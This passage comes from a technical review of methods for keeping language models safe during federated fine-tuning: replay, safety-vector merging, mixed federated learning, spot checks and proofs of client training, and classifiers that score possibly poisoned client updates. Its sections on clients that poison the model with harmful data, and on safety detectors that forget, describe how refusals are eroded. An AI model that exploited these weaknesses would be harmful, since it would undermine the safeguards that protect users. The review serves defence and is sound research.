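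The number of stored safety examples could be very small. When the training data was mathematics with harmful data mixed in, cutting the safety examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Protecting what the clients taught would take more examples. Refusal is a fairly uniform behaviour that 50 examples can represent well, but the knowledge of ten hospitals is more varied, and 50 proxy prompts would leave most of it unprotected.

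Each method thus asks something different of the server:

| Method | What it needs | Where a server could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Examples of the clients' tasks | Proxy data |
| Dark experience replay | Prompts, and the federated model's scores on them | Proxy prompts and the model itself |
| Elastic weight consolidation | An importance value for every weight | The clients, in one more upload |
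| A-GEM | The clients' gradient at every step | Proxy data, or the clients at great cost |
| Merging | Separately trained models | Its own copies |

On this evidence, dark experience replay looks the most promising for a server, followed by plain replay. None of these experiments tested it with proxy prompts in a federation.

### Merging safety into the finished model

Merging avoids the need for the clients' data altogether. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, developed a method that restores safety after fine-tuning by adding a correction to the weights. It has four steps:

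1. Start from the safety-trained model and fine-tune a copy on 500 harmful examples, so that it loses its safety. The difference between the two models is the safety vector, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$.
2. Run 128 harmful prompts with safe responses through the safe model, and find the main directions of its internal activity in each layer.
3. Project the safety vector onto these directions with a matrix $P$. This is meant to discard the parts that would damage other abilities.
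4. Add the result to the model that has learned the new task: $\theta' = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha P \delta_{\text{safe}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The table compares this with RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole safety vector. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it lists the percentage of AdvBench requests that the model refused, followed by the model's score on the new task. The score is accuracy for sorting news and questions into topics, and BLEU (a measure of word overlap with reference answers) for medical answers, both out of 100.

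| Training | News topics | Question topics | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4 / 86 | 4 / 63 | 11 / 44 |
| With the whole safety vector | 51 / 69 | 33 / 25 | 91 / 18 |
| With the projected vector | 100 / 85 | 100 / 64 | 99 / 42 |

The whole vector cut accuracy on question topics from 63% to 25%, while the projected vector left it unchanged apart from rounding or chance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results. Its accuracy did not fall on either sorting task, and its BLEU score on medical answers fell from 44 to 42. The medical result is the most relevant to a federation of hospitals, although BLEU measures word overlap, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is medically correct.

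Zhou and colleagues also found that LoRA can damage a model more than other results suggest. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on a dataset of attempts to get around refusals. Its scores for knowledge and school mathematics fell by less than two points, much as Mou and colleagues had found. But its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 68.3 to 31.4, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 81.7 to 45.8. Mou and colleagues' tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding may have missed this kind of damage. Merging only the projected part of the same safety training left both scores almost unchanged, at 68.2 and 82.4, and the model refused just as many harmful requests.

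A server could carry out all four steps without any client data. It would merge the clients' adapter into the base model after the last round and then add the correction. Doing this between rounds would be awkward because it changes weights that the clients keep frozen. The method requires a starting model that is already safe, so it could not have helped the federations that started from the pre-trained Llama2-7B. The server also has to create an unsafe model as part of the process, which it should delete afterwards.

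There are two further reasons for caution. The main experiments do not measure over-refusal, and Zhou and colleagues corrected models that one party had trained, whereas an average of many clients' adapters may have moved away from safety in a less regular way.

*CSULoRA* (2026) describes a related method that edits the adapter itself. It estimates the safety directions from the difference between a safety-trained model and the same model before safety training, then keeps the part of the adapter that lies along those directions and weakens the rest. This too needs no client data, but in a federation the weakened part would hold much of what the clients taught, so the server would have to check how much of that was left.

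### Could synthetic data stand in for client data?

If the server had text that resembled the clients' data, it could use replay much as a client does. The clients could help to produce such text without handing over their own. The usual safeguard is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result hardly depends on any single record. Formally, a procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

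$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less anyone can learn about a single record.

*Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes a way for organisations with unequal computing power to build a shared text generator. The stronger clients train it together under differential privacy. The weaker clients, which lack the computing power to train it, send noisy summaries of the kinds of text they hold and vote on samples from the generator. Their votes help correct the generator's bias towards the stronger clients' data. A server could then use the chosen samples in its safety training.

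Synthetic text can be good enough to train on directly. *POPri* (2025), which develops another method for generating it, cites an experiment in which a small model learned more from private synthetic text on the server than from federated training with differential privacy, with much less communication and computation. Where that holds, the server has a stand-in for the clients' data from the start, and the forgetting argument is much weaker. However, the federated training in that comparison added noise to protect privacy, which makes the trained model worse, so ordinary FedAvg would be harder to beat.

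*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) describes a less demanding procedure for images, in which the clients train nothing and upload only once. Each client uses a public model to turn its images into short lists of numbers, then adds up the lists for each class. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the totals over all clients. The server adds noise, calculates the average and spread for each class, and generates new images from them. The method was competitive with others that give no formal privacy guarantee, but it relies on fixed classes and has not been shown to work for text.

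It does illustrate a limit that would apply to text too. The server divides a noisy total by the number of examples $n$ to get the average, so the error from the noise is proportional to $1/n$. A class with 100 examples has ten times the error of a class with 1,000. Private synthetic data is therefore least accurate for rare material. A federation of hospitals could probably produce realistic questions about common illnesses this way. But the synthetic data would hardly reflect its few records of a rare disease, and those records may be why the hospitals wanted to train together.

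Dark experience replay might make this limit less serious. The synthetic text would only have to supply questions, and the federated model, trained on the real records, would supply the answers. A plausible question about a rare disease could then help preserve what the model learned about it, even if no synthetic record contained the right answer. Somebody would still have to think of the question, which a client could do more easily than the server.

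## Can the server's safety data and the clients' data be trained on together?

If the clients keep training on their real data while the server contributes its safety data, the server does not need stand-ins for client data. Mixed federated learning, which researchers at Google developed in 2021 and 2022, works this way and leaves the clients' data where they are. It has worked for images, text and speech, but there seems to be no published test of it with safety data.

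Augenstein, Hard and colleagues (2022), in *Mixed Federated Learning*, define the objective as a sum of two losses, which can be written with explicit weights:

$$L(\theta) = w_{\text{fed}}\, L_{\text{fed}}(\theta) + w_{\text{server}}\, L_{\text{server}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{fed}}$ is the usual federated loss on the clients' data, $L_{\text{server}}$ is the loss on the server's own data, and the weights add up to 1. A client that mixes 3% safety data into its training minimises a sum of the same form, with weights of 0.97 and 0.03. But in mixed federated learning, neither side starts with both kinds of data, so the server and the clients have to exchange something else.

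### Four ways to minimise both losses

*Jointly Learning from Decentralized (Federated) and Centralized Data to Mitigate Distribution Shift* (Augenstein, Partridge and colleagues, 2021) proposed parallel training, example transfer and one-way gradient transfer. The 2022 paper added two-way gradient transfer.

In parallel training, the server trains a copy of the model while the clients do an ordinary round:

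1. The server sends the model to the clients and keeps a copy.
2. The clients train on their own data and upload their updates. Meanwhile, the server trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps.
3. The server averages the clients' updates and merges the result with its own update.
4. The merged model is the starting point for the next round.

In effect, the server acts as one more client. The existing clients do nothing new and download no more than before, but someone has to choose the server's learning rate, number of steps and weight in the merger. The two copies also drift apart during a round, and their average may then suit neither kind of data.

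LoRA makes merging less predictable because federations usually average the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number. If the server ends a round with $A = B = 1$ and the clients end it with $A = B = -1$, both adapters change the model's weight by 1, but the averaged adapter changes it by 0. Copies that started from the same adapter should rarely end up so far apart, but the risk grows with the number of steps.

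In example transfer, the server instead sends every participating client a sample of its examples along with the model in each round. The client shuffles them into its own data, trains as usual and uploads one update. The safety training therefore happens on the clients, with data from the server. Augenstein and colleagues expected this to be the most accurate method, because the client calculates an up-to-date gradient for both kinds of data at every step. Its drawbacks are that clients have to download more and can see the server's data.

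In one-way gradient transfer, the server calculates the gradient of its loss at the start of the round and sends that to the clients with the model. A client then adds it to its own gradient at every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(g_{\text{client}}(\theta) + g_{\text{server}}(\theta_0)\big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model at the start of the round and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The client recalculates its own gradient as the weights change, but the server's gradient stays fixed, so it becomes stale. The download also doubles, because the server's gradient has as many numbers as the weights being trained.

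The two-weight example shows how a stale safety gradient can raise the safety loss. Federated training ended at (1, 0), with a client loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-1)^2$ and a safety loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2)^2$. The safety gradient there is (1, 1). If the clients take five steps of size 0.1 with this fixed gradient added to their own, the safety loss falls from 0.5 to 0.004. After 20 steps it is 1.76, more than three times its starting value, because the fixed gradient keeps lowering both weights long after their sum passes zero. Shorter rounds or smaller steps prevent this.

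Two-way gradient transfer combines parallel training with an exchange of gradients. The server still trains its own copy, but at each step it adds an estimate of the clients' average gradient to its own gradient, and the clients add an estimate of the server's gradient to theirs. Both copies therefore move towards a minimum of the combined loss, and the server merges them at the end of the round. The estimates come from the previous round, so they too can be stale. The method also has the larger download of gradient transfer and the extra settings of parallel training.

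The clients need not upload anything more. If they use plain gradient descent, the server can work out their average gradient from the updates:

$$\bar g_{\text{fed}} = -\frac{\sum_i \Delta_i}{\eta \sum_i K_i} - g_{\text{server}}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the total change that client $i$ made to the weights and $K_i$ is its number of steps. Only sums over clients appear in the formula, so it should be compatible with secure aggregation. It does not hold for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient before each step.

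### What happened in the experiments?

Augenstein and colleagues first tested mixing on a phone camera classifier that detects whether the person in a portrait is smiling. People tend to delete portraits in which they aren't smiling, so phones would hold few unsmiling ones. The researchers simulated this with CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Each client held only smiling portraits of a single celebrity, and the server held all the unsmiling ones. Training ran for 5,000 rounds, each with 100 of the 8,408 training clients. The test used both kinds of portrait from 935 other celebrities.

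Parallel training, example transfer and one-way gradient transfer all produced a far more accurate classifier than federated training alone. The 2022 version of the experiment used two-way gradient transfer instead of example transfer. In that version, mixed training produced a classifier that matched one trained on all the data in one place. It had a probability of over 0.95 of ranking a random smiling face above a random unsmiling one.

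A federation whose clients have no safety data has a similar gap. The clients may hold thousands of examples of complying with a request and none of refusing one, so a model that always complies fits their data. The server has the missing examples of refusal. The comparison is imperfect, though, because recognising smiles is the classifier's whole task, while refusing is only a small part of a language model's task.

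The 2022 paper also tested a language model, very small by current standards, that predicted the next character in a text. The 342,477 training clients held posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, and the server held 6.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The federated loss had a weight of 0.73 and the server's loss 0.27. On a mixture of both kinds of text, the model trained only by federated training predicted fewer than 45% of characters correctly. All three mixing methods reached about 60%, close to a model trained on the combined data. They also did well on each kind of text separately, whereas the model trained without mixing was clearly worse on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a server's text without losing what it learns from clients, at least when both kinds of text require the same skill.

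Training on the server's data first and the clients' data afterwards worked less well. Augenstein and colleagues tried this in 2021 but gave up on it because the model lost accuracy on the server's data. They report no figures for this. If the server's data were safety data, this would be safety training before the first round, so the result fits the evidence that fine-tuning erodes refusals.

Google later used parallel training in a product. *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training* (Hard, Partridge and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model with about 320,000 weights to recognise phrases such as "Hey Google". Phones kept recordings only when the assistant had activated or nearly activated, so the clients had no clearly unrelated sounds. They also had no recordings from smart speakers, where the model would also have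 to work. The server's data supplied both.

In each round, 400 phones trained the model while the server took 500,000 steps. Hard and colleagues then gave the server's model ten times the weight of the federated one. In a live test on phones, an indirect measure of false activations was 19% to 23% lower than with a model trained only on a server. Federated training alone, with the same filtering of client data, lowered it by 8.6% to 11%. Correct activations changed by between −10% and +4.1%, so there was no clear loss. The two tests were a month apart, and the researchers had to adjust for changes in the control model.

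The ten-to-one weighting came from simulations. A federation meant mainly to preserve its clients' knowledge would presumably give the server far less weight, but a suitable weight for safety data is unknown.

### Which algorithm suffers when the losses disagree?

If every client takes only one step per round, parallel training and both kinds of gradient transfer are effectively the same algorithm. They differ in how they handle longer rounds, when the clients' weights move away from the model the server sent.

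Augenstein and colleagues derived upper bounds on the number of rounds each algorithm needs. Parallel training needs more rounds when the two losses have very different gradients. One-way gradient transfer does not have this problem, but it is sensitive to noise in the server's gradient because it uses a single estimate for the whole round. The bound for two-way gradient transfer also does not depend on how much the gradients differ, and the method is less sensitive to noise than one-way transfer.

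They estimated the disagreement from the gradients during training. With $g_{\text{fed}}$ and $g_{\text{server}}$ as the gradients of the two losses, their measure simplifies to

$$\tilde G^2 = w_{\text{fed}}\, w_{\text{server}}\, \lVert g_{\text{fed}} - g_{\text{server}} \rVert^2$$

The largest value was 49.04 for the smile classifier and 0.03 for the language model. As the bounds suggest, parallel training was slower than gradient transfer for the classifier, and all three methods were about equally fast for the language model.

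A federation could make the same measurement with its safety data, since the server needs only the clients' average gradient. But a single measurement at the start could mislead. In the two-weight example, the measure is 0.5 at (1, 0) with equal weights because the model has not yet learned safety, even though the losses are fully compatible. It falls to 0 at (1, −1), where both losses are 0. A large value that persists during training is better evidence of a real conflict.

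Two-way gradient transfer is less stable at high learning rates, which offsets some of its theoretical advantage. In the language experiment, it tended to diverge at rates above 1.0, while parallel training still converged at 3.0 and one-way gradient transfer at 5.0. The higher rates did not reduce the number of rounds, so the main drawback is that two-way transfer needs more careful tuning. The theoretical bounds are also loose, and the main analysis assumes that all clients have similar data. Augenstein and colleagues say that extending the analysis to clients with different data does not materially change the results.

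### Which algorithm suits safety data?

Example transfer looks like the simplest choice. The 2022 paper set it aside because the server would usually have to send too much data. That objection is weak for safety data, because 3% of a client's 500 examples is only 15, or about 15 kilobytes at 1,000 characters each. An adapter with 4.194 million weights, like the one in OpenFedLLM, is about 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The examples would add less than 0.2% to the download, while gradient transfer would double it.

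Sending new examples in each round would also improve on the method of Al Mamun and colleagues, in which each client reused the same 15. Over 30 rounds, a client would train on up to 450 different safety examples without ever holding more than 15 at a time, so its training could cover many more kinds of harm with less repetition. The server could also change the mixture between rounds, for instance by sending more examples about fraud if its tests showed the model becoming less careful about it.

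Gradient transfer is more attractive for safety data than the bounds suggest. The server's gradient is noisy because the server calculates it on a sample of its data. In the language experiment, one-way gradient transfer called for batches of 12,800 examples, which the researchers halved to save computation, while the other methods used 800. A safety set with 1,000 examples is small enough for the server to calculate the gradient on all of it, which removes the sampling noise, although the gradient can still become stale. The server can also change how much weight safety gets in training without changing anyone's data.

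The choice of method could depend on confidentiality. The server can share public refusal examples with any client, but it may also hold reports of real abuse, or harmful requests that its operator wants to keep secret. Example transfer would reveal these to every client. Gradients reveal less, but Augenstein and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed sensitive information from them. With parallel training, the clients receive only the merged model.

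Parallel training would also let the server do work that clients' devices can't handle. In a film-recommendation experiment, Augenstein and colleagues moved one computationally heavy part of the loss to the server. This cut the clients' computation by more than 99.9% and communication by more than 93.9%, with no loss of quality. These reductions came from a large table of films, so the figures would be different for a language model. But safety training can also require a lot of computation, for example if long responses have to be judged by a large model that a phone could not run.

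### Does it help if the server and clients take turns?

A simpler design needs no exchange of examples or gradients. The server trains on safety data after each round and sends the corrected model out for the next one. In the two-weight example, suppose that each side trains until its own loss is 0 before handing over:

| After training by | Weights | Client loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
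| Clients | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Server | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Clients | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Server | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.031 | 0 |
| Clients | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 0.031 |
| Server | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.008 | 0 |

A single server pass after the last round, as in the design of Ye and colleagues but with safety data only, would leave the client loss at 0.125. If the server repeats its step after each round of client training, the loss after each step is a quarter of the loss after the previous one, and the model approaches (1, −1). This works because the clients restore $w_1$ but don't change $w_2$, so part of each correction survives.

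It fails if the clients' data oppose safety. Suppose that some of the data show compliance with harmful requests and pull $w_2$ back towards 0, so that the client loss becomes

$$L_{\text{client}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_2^2$$

The clients now return the model to (1, 0) in every round, and the server moves it back to (0.5, −0.5). However many rounds they run, the client loss is 0.25 after the server's turn and the safety loss is 0.5 after the clients' turn. When Zhao and colleagues alternated biased and unbiased data, the bias similarly returned each time.

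Training on both losses together at least reaches a compromise. With equal weights, their sum is smallest at (2/3, −1/3), where the client loss is 0.111 and the safety loss is 0.056. Example transfer would lead to this point. Parallel training in which each side fully minimises its own loss before merging would instead settle at (0.75, −0.25), where the sum is 0.188 rather than 0.167, which is the weakness the bounds describe.

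No algorithm can bring both losses to 0 here, because no pair of weights satisfies both. Emphasizing the safety loss would only shift the compromise toward safety. The remedy is to change the data. In FedDetox, Zhu and colleagues had clients replace harmful responses with refusals. Real federations probably fall between the two versions of the example, since even harmless data can weaken refusals somewhat.

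### Mixed training in 2025 and 2026

*Unlocking the Value of Decentralized Data* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) directly compares taking turns with merging in image classification. The experiments simulated 500 clients and a server with 1,000 images of the same kind as the clients'. In one design, the server fine-tuned the averaged model after every round. In another, it trained a separate model and merged it with the clients' models, much as in parallel training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. "Harder" means that the clients' data differed more and their updates arrived later.

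| Training | ResNet, harder | ResNet, easier | ViT with LoRA, harder | ViT with LoRA, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients only (FedAvg) | 52.6 | 68.5 | 49.9 | 80.8 |
| Server only | 53.2 | 53.2 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Taking turns | 58.7 | 63.3 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| Merging | 62.2 | 69.6 | 86.4 | 88.7 |

Taking turns usually helped, but in the easier setting the ResNet model, which trained all its weights, lost about five points. It had learned more from the clients' data than it could from the server's few images, and fine-tuning on those images apparently undid some of that learning. Merging avoided the loss. Both designs greatly helped the model trained with LoRA, but its architecture also differs from ResNet's, so LoRA may not explain the difference. Safety data would be a harder test because they differ in kind from the clients' data.

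The researchers' own method, Feddle, outperformed both designs in all but one of these settings, where merging scored 0.1 points higher. Its server uses its data only to set how much of each client's update to add or subtract, not to train the model's weights. Because the server adjusts so few numbers, fitting them to its small dataset can do little to overwrite what the model learned from the clients' data. With safety data, the server could give more weight to the updates that best preserve refusals, but it could hardly produce a refusal that no client's update contains. The method also needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

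For language models, the method closest to example transfer is *PubSwap* (Nayak, Askin and colleagues, 2026). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Clients train LoRA adapters on private problems and, at regular intervals, on a shared set of public ones. For each public problem, each client sends the server several answers from its model. If fewer than half of a client's answers are correct, the server replaces some of the wrong ones with correct answers from other clients. The method improved on standard federated baselines in mathematical and medical reasoning.

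Nayak and colleagues did not test safety, but the public problems could be harmful requests, with refusals counted as correct. A client whose model had begun to comply would then learn from the refusals of other clients' models. If every client's model complied with a request, there would be no refusal to learn from, and the server would have to write one.

Joint training can also take place entirely on the server, as in *Server-Side Surrogate Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Kang, Tu and Lee, 2026). Each client condenses its images into a few artificial images per class and uploads them. In every round, the server trains on them together with the artificial images it kept from earlier tasks. Average accuracy was up to 31.1 points higher than with the best of eight other methods, and clients needed as little as 11% of the computation that FedAvg requires of them.

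If this worked for text, the server could add its safety data to the pool and train on it together with everything the clients had contributed. By default, though, the artificial images start out as real ones, and this version has no formal privacy guarantee. Kang and colleagues also describe a version that starts from noise and has one. Condensing a hospital's written records would also be a different problem from condensing small pictures with class labels.

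Most current work on safety in federated learning does not train on the server's safety data and the clients' data together. In Ma and colleagues' method, for example, the server estimates how risky each client's update is and weights it accordingly, but has no safety loss of its own. The closest tests of joint training are in *Unforgotten Safety*, where a single company holds both the safety data and a user's uploaded data, so it can put them in the same batch.

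It therefore remains untested whether mixed federated learning can teach a language model to refuse while preserving what it learns from the clients' data. A useful experiment would compare a single final pass by the server with example transfer, gradient transfer and parallel training, and would vary how much of the client data opposes safety, since the two-weight example suggests that this determines whether repetition works. The choice of optimiser also needs testing, because Augenstein and colleagues tried Adam only briefly, on the server and with one-way gradient transfer, and left the other algorithms for later work.

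## What happens when some clients are unsafe or cannot be checked?

Local safety training works only if the clients do it, and the server cannot check this directly. At the end of a round it receives only an adapter, which doesn't show whether the client mixed in its 15 safety examples, whether those examples were good, or what else was in the data. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit notes more generally in *Data pipeline challenges of privacy preserving federated learning* (2024) that an organisation cannot assess the quality of training data it cannot look at.

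The effect depends on what these clients train on instead of safety data. Suppose ten clients hold 500 examples each, and 3% of each client's examples are safety data. If three clients replace their safety data with ordinary instructions, the overall share falls to 2.1%, which probably does little damage. If those three clients hold only harmful examples, the federation has 1,500 harmful examples and only 105 safety examples, all from the other seven clients.

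A client may hold harmful data without knowing it, skip the safety training to save effort, or act in bad faith. A client acting in bad faith can misuse even the safety data to make the shared model refuse harmless topics.

### Harmful data that clients do not know about

The harmful data on a client's device might be angry emails or a programmer's notes on insecure code. FedDetox, in which clients replace the answers to unsafe prompts with refusals, depends on a small classifier to find those prompts. Zhu and colleagues trained it to copy the much larger Llama Guard 3 on about 14,000 examples, using a loss with two parts:

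$$L = \alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\sigma(z_S/T)\,\|\,\sigma(z_T/T)\right) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{CE}}$$

$z_S$ and $z_T$ are the raw scores of the small and large classifiers, $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities, $T$ softens those probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term trains the small classifier to match the large one, including how confident it is. The second trains it to predict the correct labels, which helps where Llama Guard missed something harmful.

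In the clients' preference training, the loss for a flagged prompt $x$ with refusal $y_w$ and original answer $y_l$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the model $\pi_\theta$ makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely than a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. The parameter $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from that reference. Discarding the example does not train the model to prefer the refusal, which probably explains why replacing the answers preserved refusals better.

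In other safety tests, FedDetox also returned the model to about its original level of safety, but that level was low. The model fully answered 24% of XSTest's harmful prompts before federation, 44% after training on unfiltered data, and 25% after training on data cleaned by FedDetox. An automated method for getting around refusals succeeded in 67% of cases on the original model and 61% after cleaning, so the model had little protection against determined users either way.

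Truthfulness recovered less, with a TruthfulQA score of 33.9 after training on unfiltered data and 38.9 after FedDetox. The classifier judges whether a prompt is unsafe, so it would not catch a false answer to a harmless question.

A small copy may also miss the harmful examples that the large classifier misses. Llama Guard 3 caught almost none of the harmful examples in Noh and Baek's federation until they fine-tuned it. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often their classifier is wrong.

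Cleaning data on the device has a major advantage in that it works one example at a time. If 40% of a client's data is harmful, the model can still learn from the other 60%, whereas a server that evaluates whole updates has to accept or suppress both together. But the server cannot verify whether a client ran the classifier, so FedDetox suits well-intentioned clients.

### Clients that skip the work

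*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) defines a free-rider as a client that avoids local training, submits fake updates and still benefits from the shared model. Such a client may mean no harm and only want the finished model or a reward for taking part, as *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) points out. Safety training gives clients a reason to free-ride in a milder way, by doing their ordinary training but leaving out the safety examples. Those examples do nothing for a client's own tasks and might make its copy of the model refuse more.

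Authentication can show where an update came from and that nobody altered it on the way, but it cannot show that the sender performed the prescribed training. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *SoK*, which reviews 29 systems in which devices hand some or all of their training to another machine. A phone too weak to train a language model might rely on such a system, and then even its owner might not know whether the safety data were used.

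One remedy is to repeat a sample of the training. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, designed a spot check that keeps the data private:

1. Before training, each client publishes a cryptographic commitment to its data, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents it cannot change later. It also commits to the result of each training step.
2. A committee picks some steps at random and repeats them using secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate with data that none of them can see.
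3. The committee compares its result with the client's. Different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so it allows a margin that it measured beforehand on honest training.
4. If the difference is too large, the committee excludes the update and the client loses a deposit.

When the committee checked every tested step, it caught all the manipulated updates and rejected no honest ones, but checking everything is very slow. For a small image model and five clients, checking 1% of steps made verification and aggregation about 99 times faster than doing all the training under secure computation.

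If the committee checks each step with probability $p$, it catches a client that cheats on $m$ steps with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.01$, a client that cheats on 30 steps has a 26% chance of being caught, and one that cheats on 300 has a 95% chance. The deposit therefore has to deter clients that expect to cheat only a few times.

The check verifies that a client trained on the data it committed to. Su and colleagues say that it does not catch a client that trains faithfully on harmful data. It could, however, catch a client that leaves out safety data if the server supplied the safety examples. Each client would then open only its commitments to those examples, showing that they were in its dataset while keeping the rest of its data hidden. Su and colleagues did not test this.

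A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its data or training without revealing either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses these proofs to show that a fine-tuned model came from a declared training program and a committed dataset, and that the data met agreed quotas. A minimum share of safety data could presumably be one of those quotas.

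George, Mishra and Abidin (2026), in *PoCoFL*, let a federation choose which rules its clients must prove they followed. One of their rules limits how much performance a client's update may lose on earlier tasks. A federation could write a similar rule for refusals:

$$L_{\text{safety}}(\theta_k) \le L_{\text{safety}}(\theta_{\text{start}}) + \epsilon$$

Client $k$'s training could then raise the loss on a public safety set by at most $\epsilon$ over the model it received. Because this would check the result of the training, the client would not have to use a fixed share of safety data, such as 3%. A server that can see the client's adapter could measure this loss itself, so it would need a proof only if the adapter were hidden.

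Such a proof has the same limit as the spot check. It covers the data the client committed to but, as George and colleagues note, cannot show that those data are genuine or representative. They expect the EU's AI Act to increase demand for such evidence. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

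The server can also use a client's hardware to check the training. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), a protected part of the client's processor records which steps the training program takes and how it uses its data and weights. The processor signs the record, and the server accepts the update only if the record matches the expected program. This added little time or memory use on Raspberry Pi computers, but those are far too small to train the language models discussed here. The method guards against tampering with the training, but a client's own data can be harmful even without tampering.

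### Clients acting in bad faith

A few unsafe clients can undo most of a federated model's safety. When Tao and colleagues gave harmful data to two of ten clients and LMSYS-Chat conversations to the rest, Llama3.1-8B's MD-Judge safety score fell from about 76 to 20.77. It fell to 14.81 with three unsafe clients. The MT-1 score rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.18, so a test of general helpfulness would not have detected the loss of safety.

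Their remedy, Safe-FedLLM, has the server score the clients' updates. Before the federation starts, the server simulates clients with harmless and harmful data and trains a simple classifier to tell their adapters apart. The classifier looks only at how the adapter's $B$ matrices in the first layer have changed. If $x$ is the list of those changes, scaled to a standard length, then the estimated probability that the update is harmful is

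$$s = \sigma(a^\top x + c)$$

where training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $c$. The server turns these estimates into a trust factor $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each client, and changes the FedAvg weights to

$$p_i = \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_j n_j w_j}$$

where $n_i$ is the client's number of examples. Take the hospital with 300 examples and the clinic with 100. If the hospital's trust factor is 0.1 and the clinic's is 1, the hospital's share of the average falls from 0.75 to 0.23. If the average trust factor in a round is very low, the server skips the round.

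Tao and colleagues tested three versions. One scores every local training step, one scores only the finished update, and the "shadow" version scores a second adapter that the client trains only for scoring. The table gives MD-Judge scores, with BeaverTails as the harmful data.

| Federation | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| All clients honest, FedAvg | 75.77 | 53.85 |
| Three of ten unsafe, FedAvg | 14.81 | 7.88 |
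| Best of seven older defences | 20.58 | 7.69 |
| Scoring every step | 76.35 | 52.50 |
| Scoring the finished update | 65.96 | 54.81 |
| Scoring a shadow adapter | 77.12 | 51.35 |

The older defences, most of which look for updates that differ from the rest, barely helped. Safe-FedLLM did far better, but it mostly returned the model to the level of an honest federation. This is expected, because suppressing harmful updates does not teach a model to refuse. A federation with WildChat data would still need safety training to get much above 54.

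Training took 3.2% longer, at 2 hours and 40 minutes instead of 2 hours and 35. The shadow version raises the memory needed for training from about 21 to 41 gigabytes, which the client has to supply. The client also trains the shadow adapter, so this safeguard again relies partly on the party it is meant to check.

The classifier has other practical limits. It works for only one base model, requires clients to start their adapters from the same random numbers as in the simulation, and becomes less accurate in later rounds as the shared model changes.

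False alarms may be a bigger problem in a varied federation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues warn that defences based on unusual updates often reject honest clients with unusual data. In *Scalability challenges in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), also from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, two researchers at the University of Liverpool say that malicious updates are hard to distinguish from poor ones. Safe-FedLLM looks for signs of harmful data that it has been trained to recognise, which should help. But in each of its tests all the honest clients held conversations from a single collection, so the tests do not show how it would treat a poison control centre whose data include answers about lethal doses. If the server suppressed that client's updates, the model would never learn what the centre knows, and users would be no better off than if the model had learned it and then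 forgotten it.

### When the server's detector forgets

A classifier trained on known kinds of harm may miss new kinds, so the server has to keep training it. That training can make the classifier forget how to detect the old kinds, so catastrophic forgetting can affect the server's own safeguards as well as the shared model.

In Safe-FCL, Ma and colleagues studied a federation of ten clients, three of them unsafe. The stages covered four kinds of harm in turn: physical and public safety, privacy, deception, and digital security. After each stage, they measured the model's average MD-Judge score on all the kinds covered so far.

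| Method | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 41.26 | 59.44 | 42.89 | 52.62 |
| Safe-FedLLM, every step | 85.31 | 93.48 | 53.14 | 93.65 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow adapter | 48.25 | 95.11 | 83.37 | 95.34 |
| Safe-FCL | 92.31 | 96.62 | 87.57 | 95.98 |

The average score for the version of Safe-FedLLM that scores every step fell from 93.48 to 53.14 when the third kind of harm was introduced. The score on the first kind alone fell from 96.04 to 43.12, so the model had also become unsafe where it had been safe.

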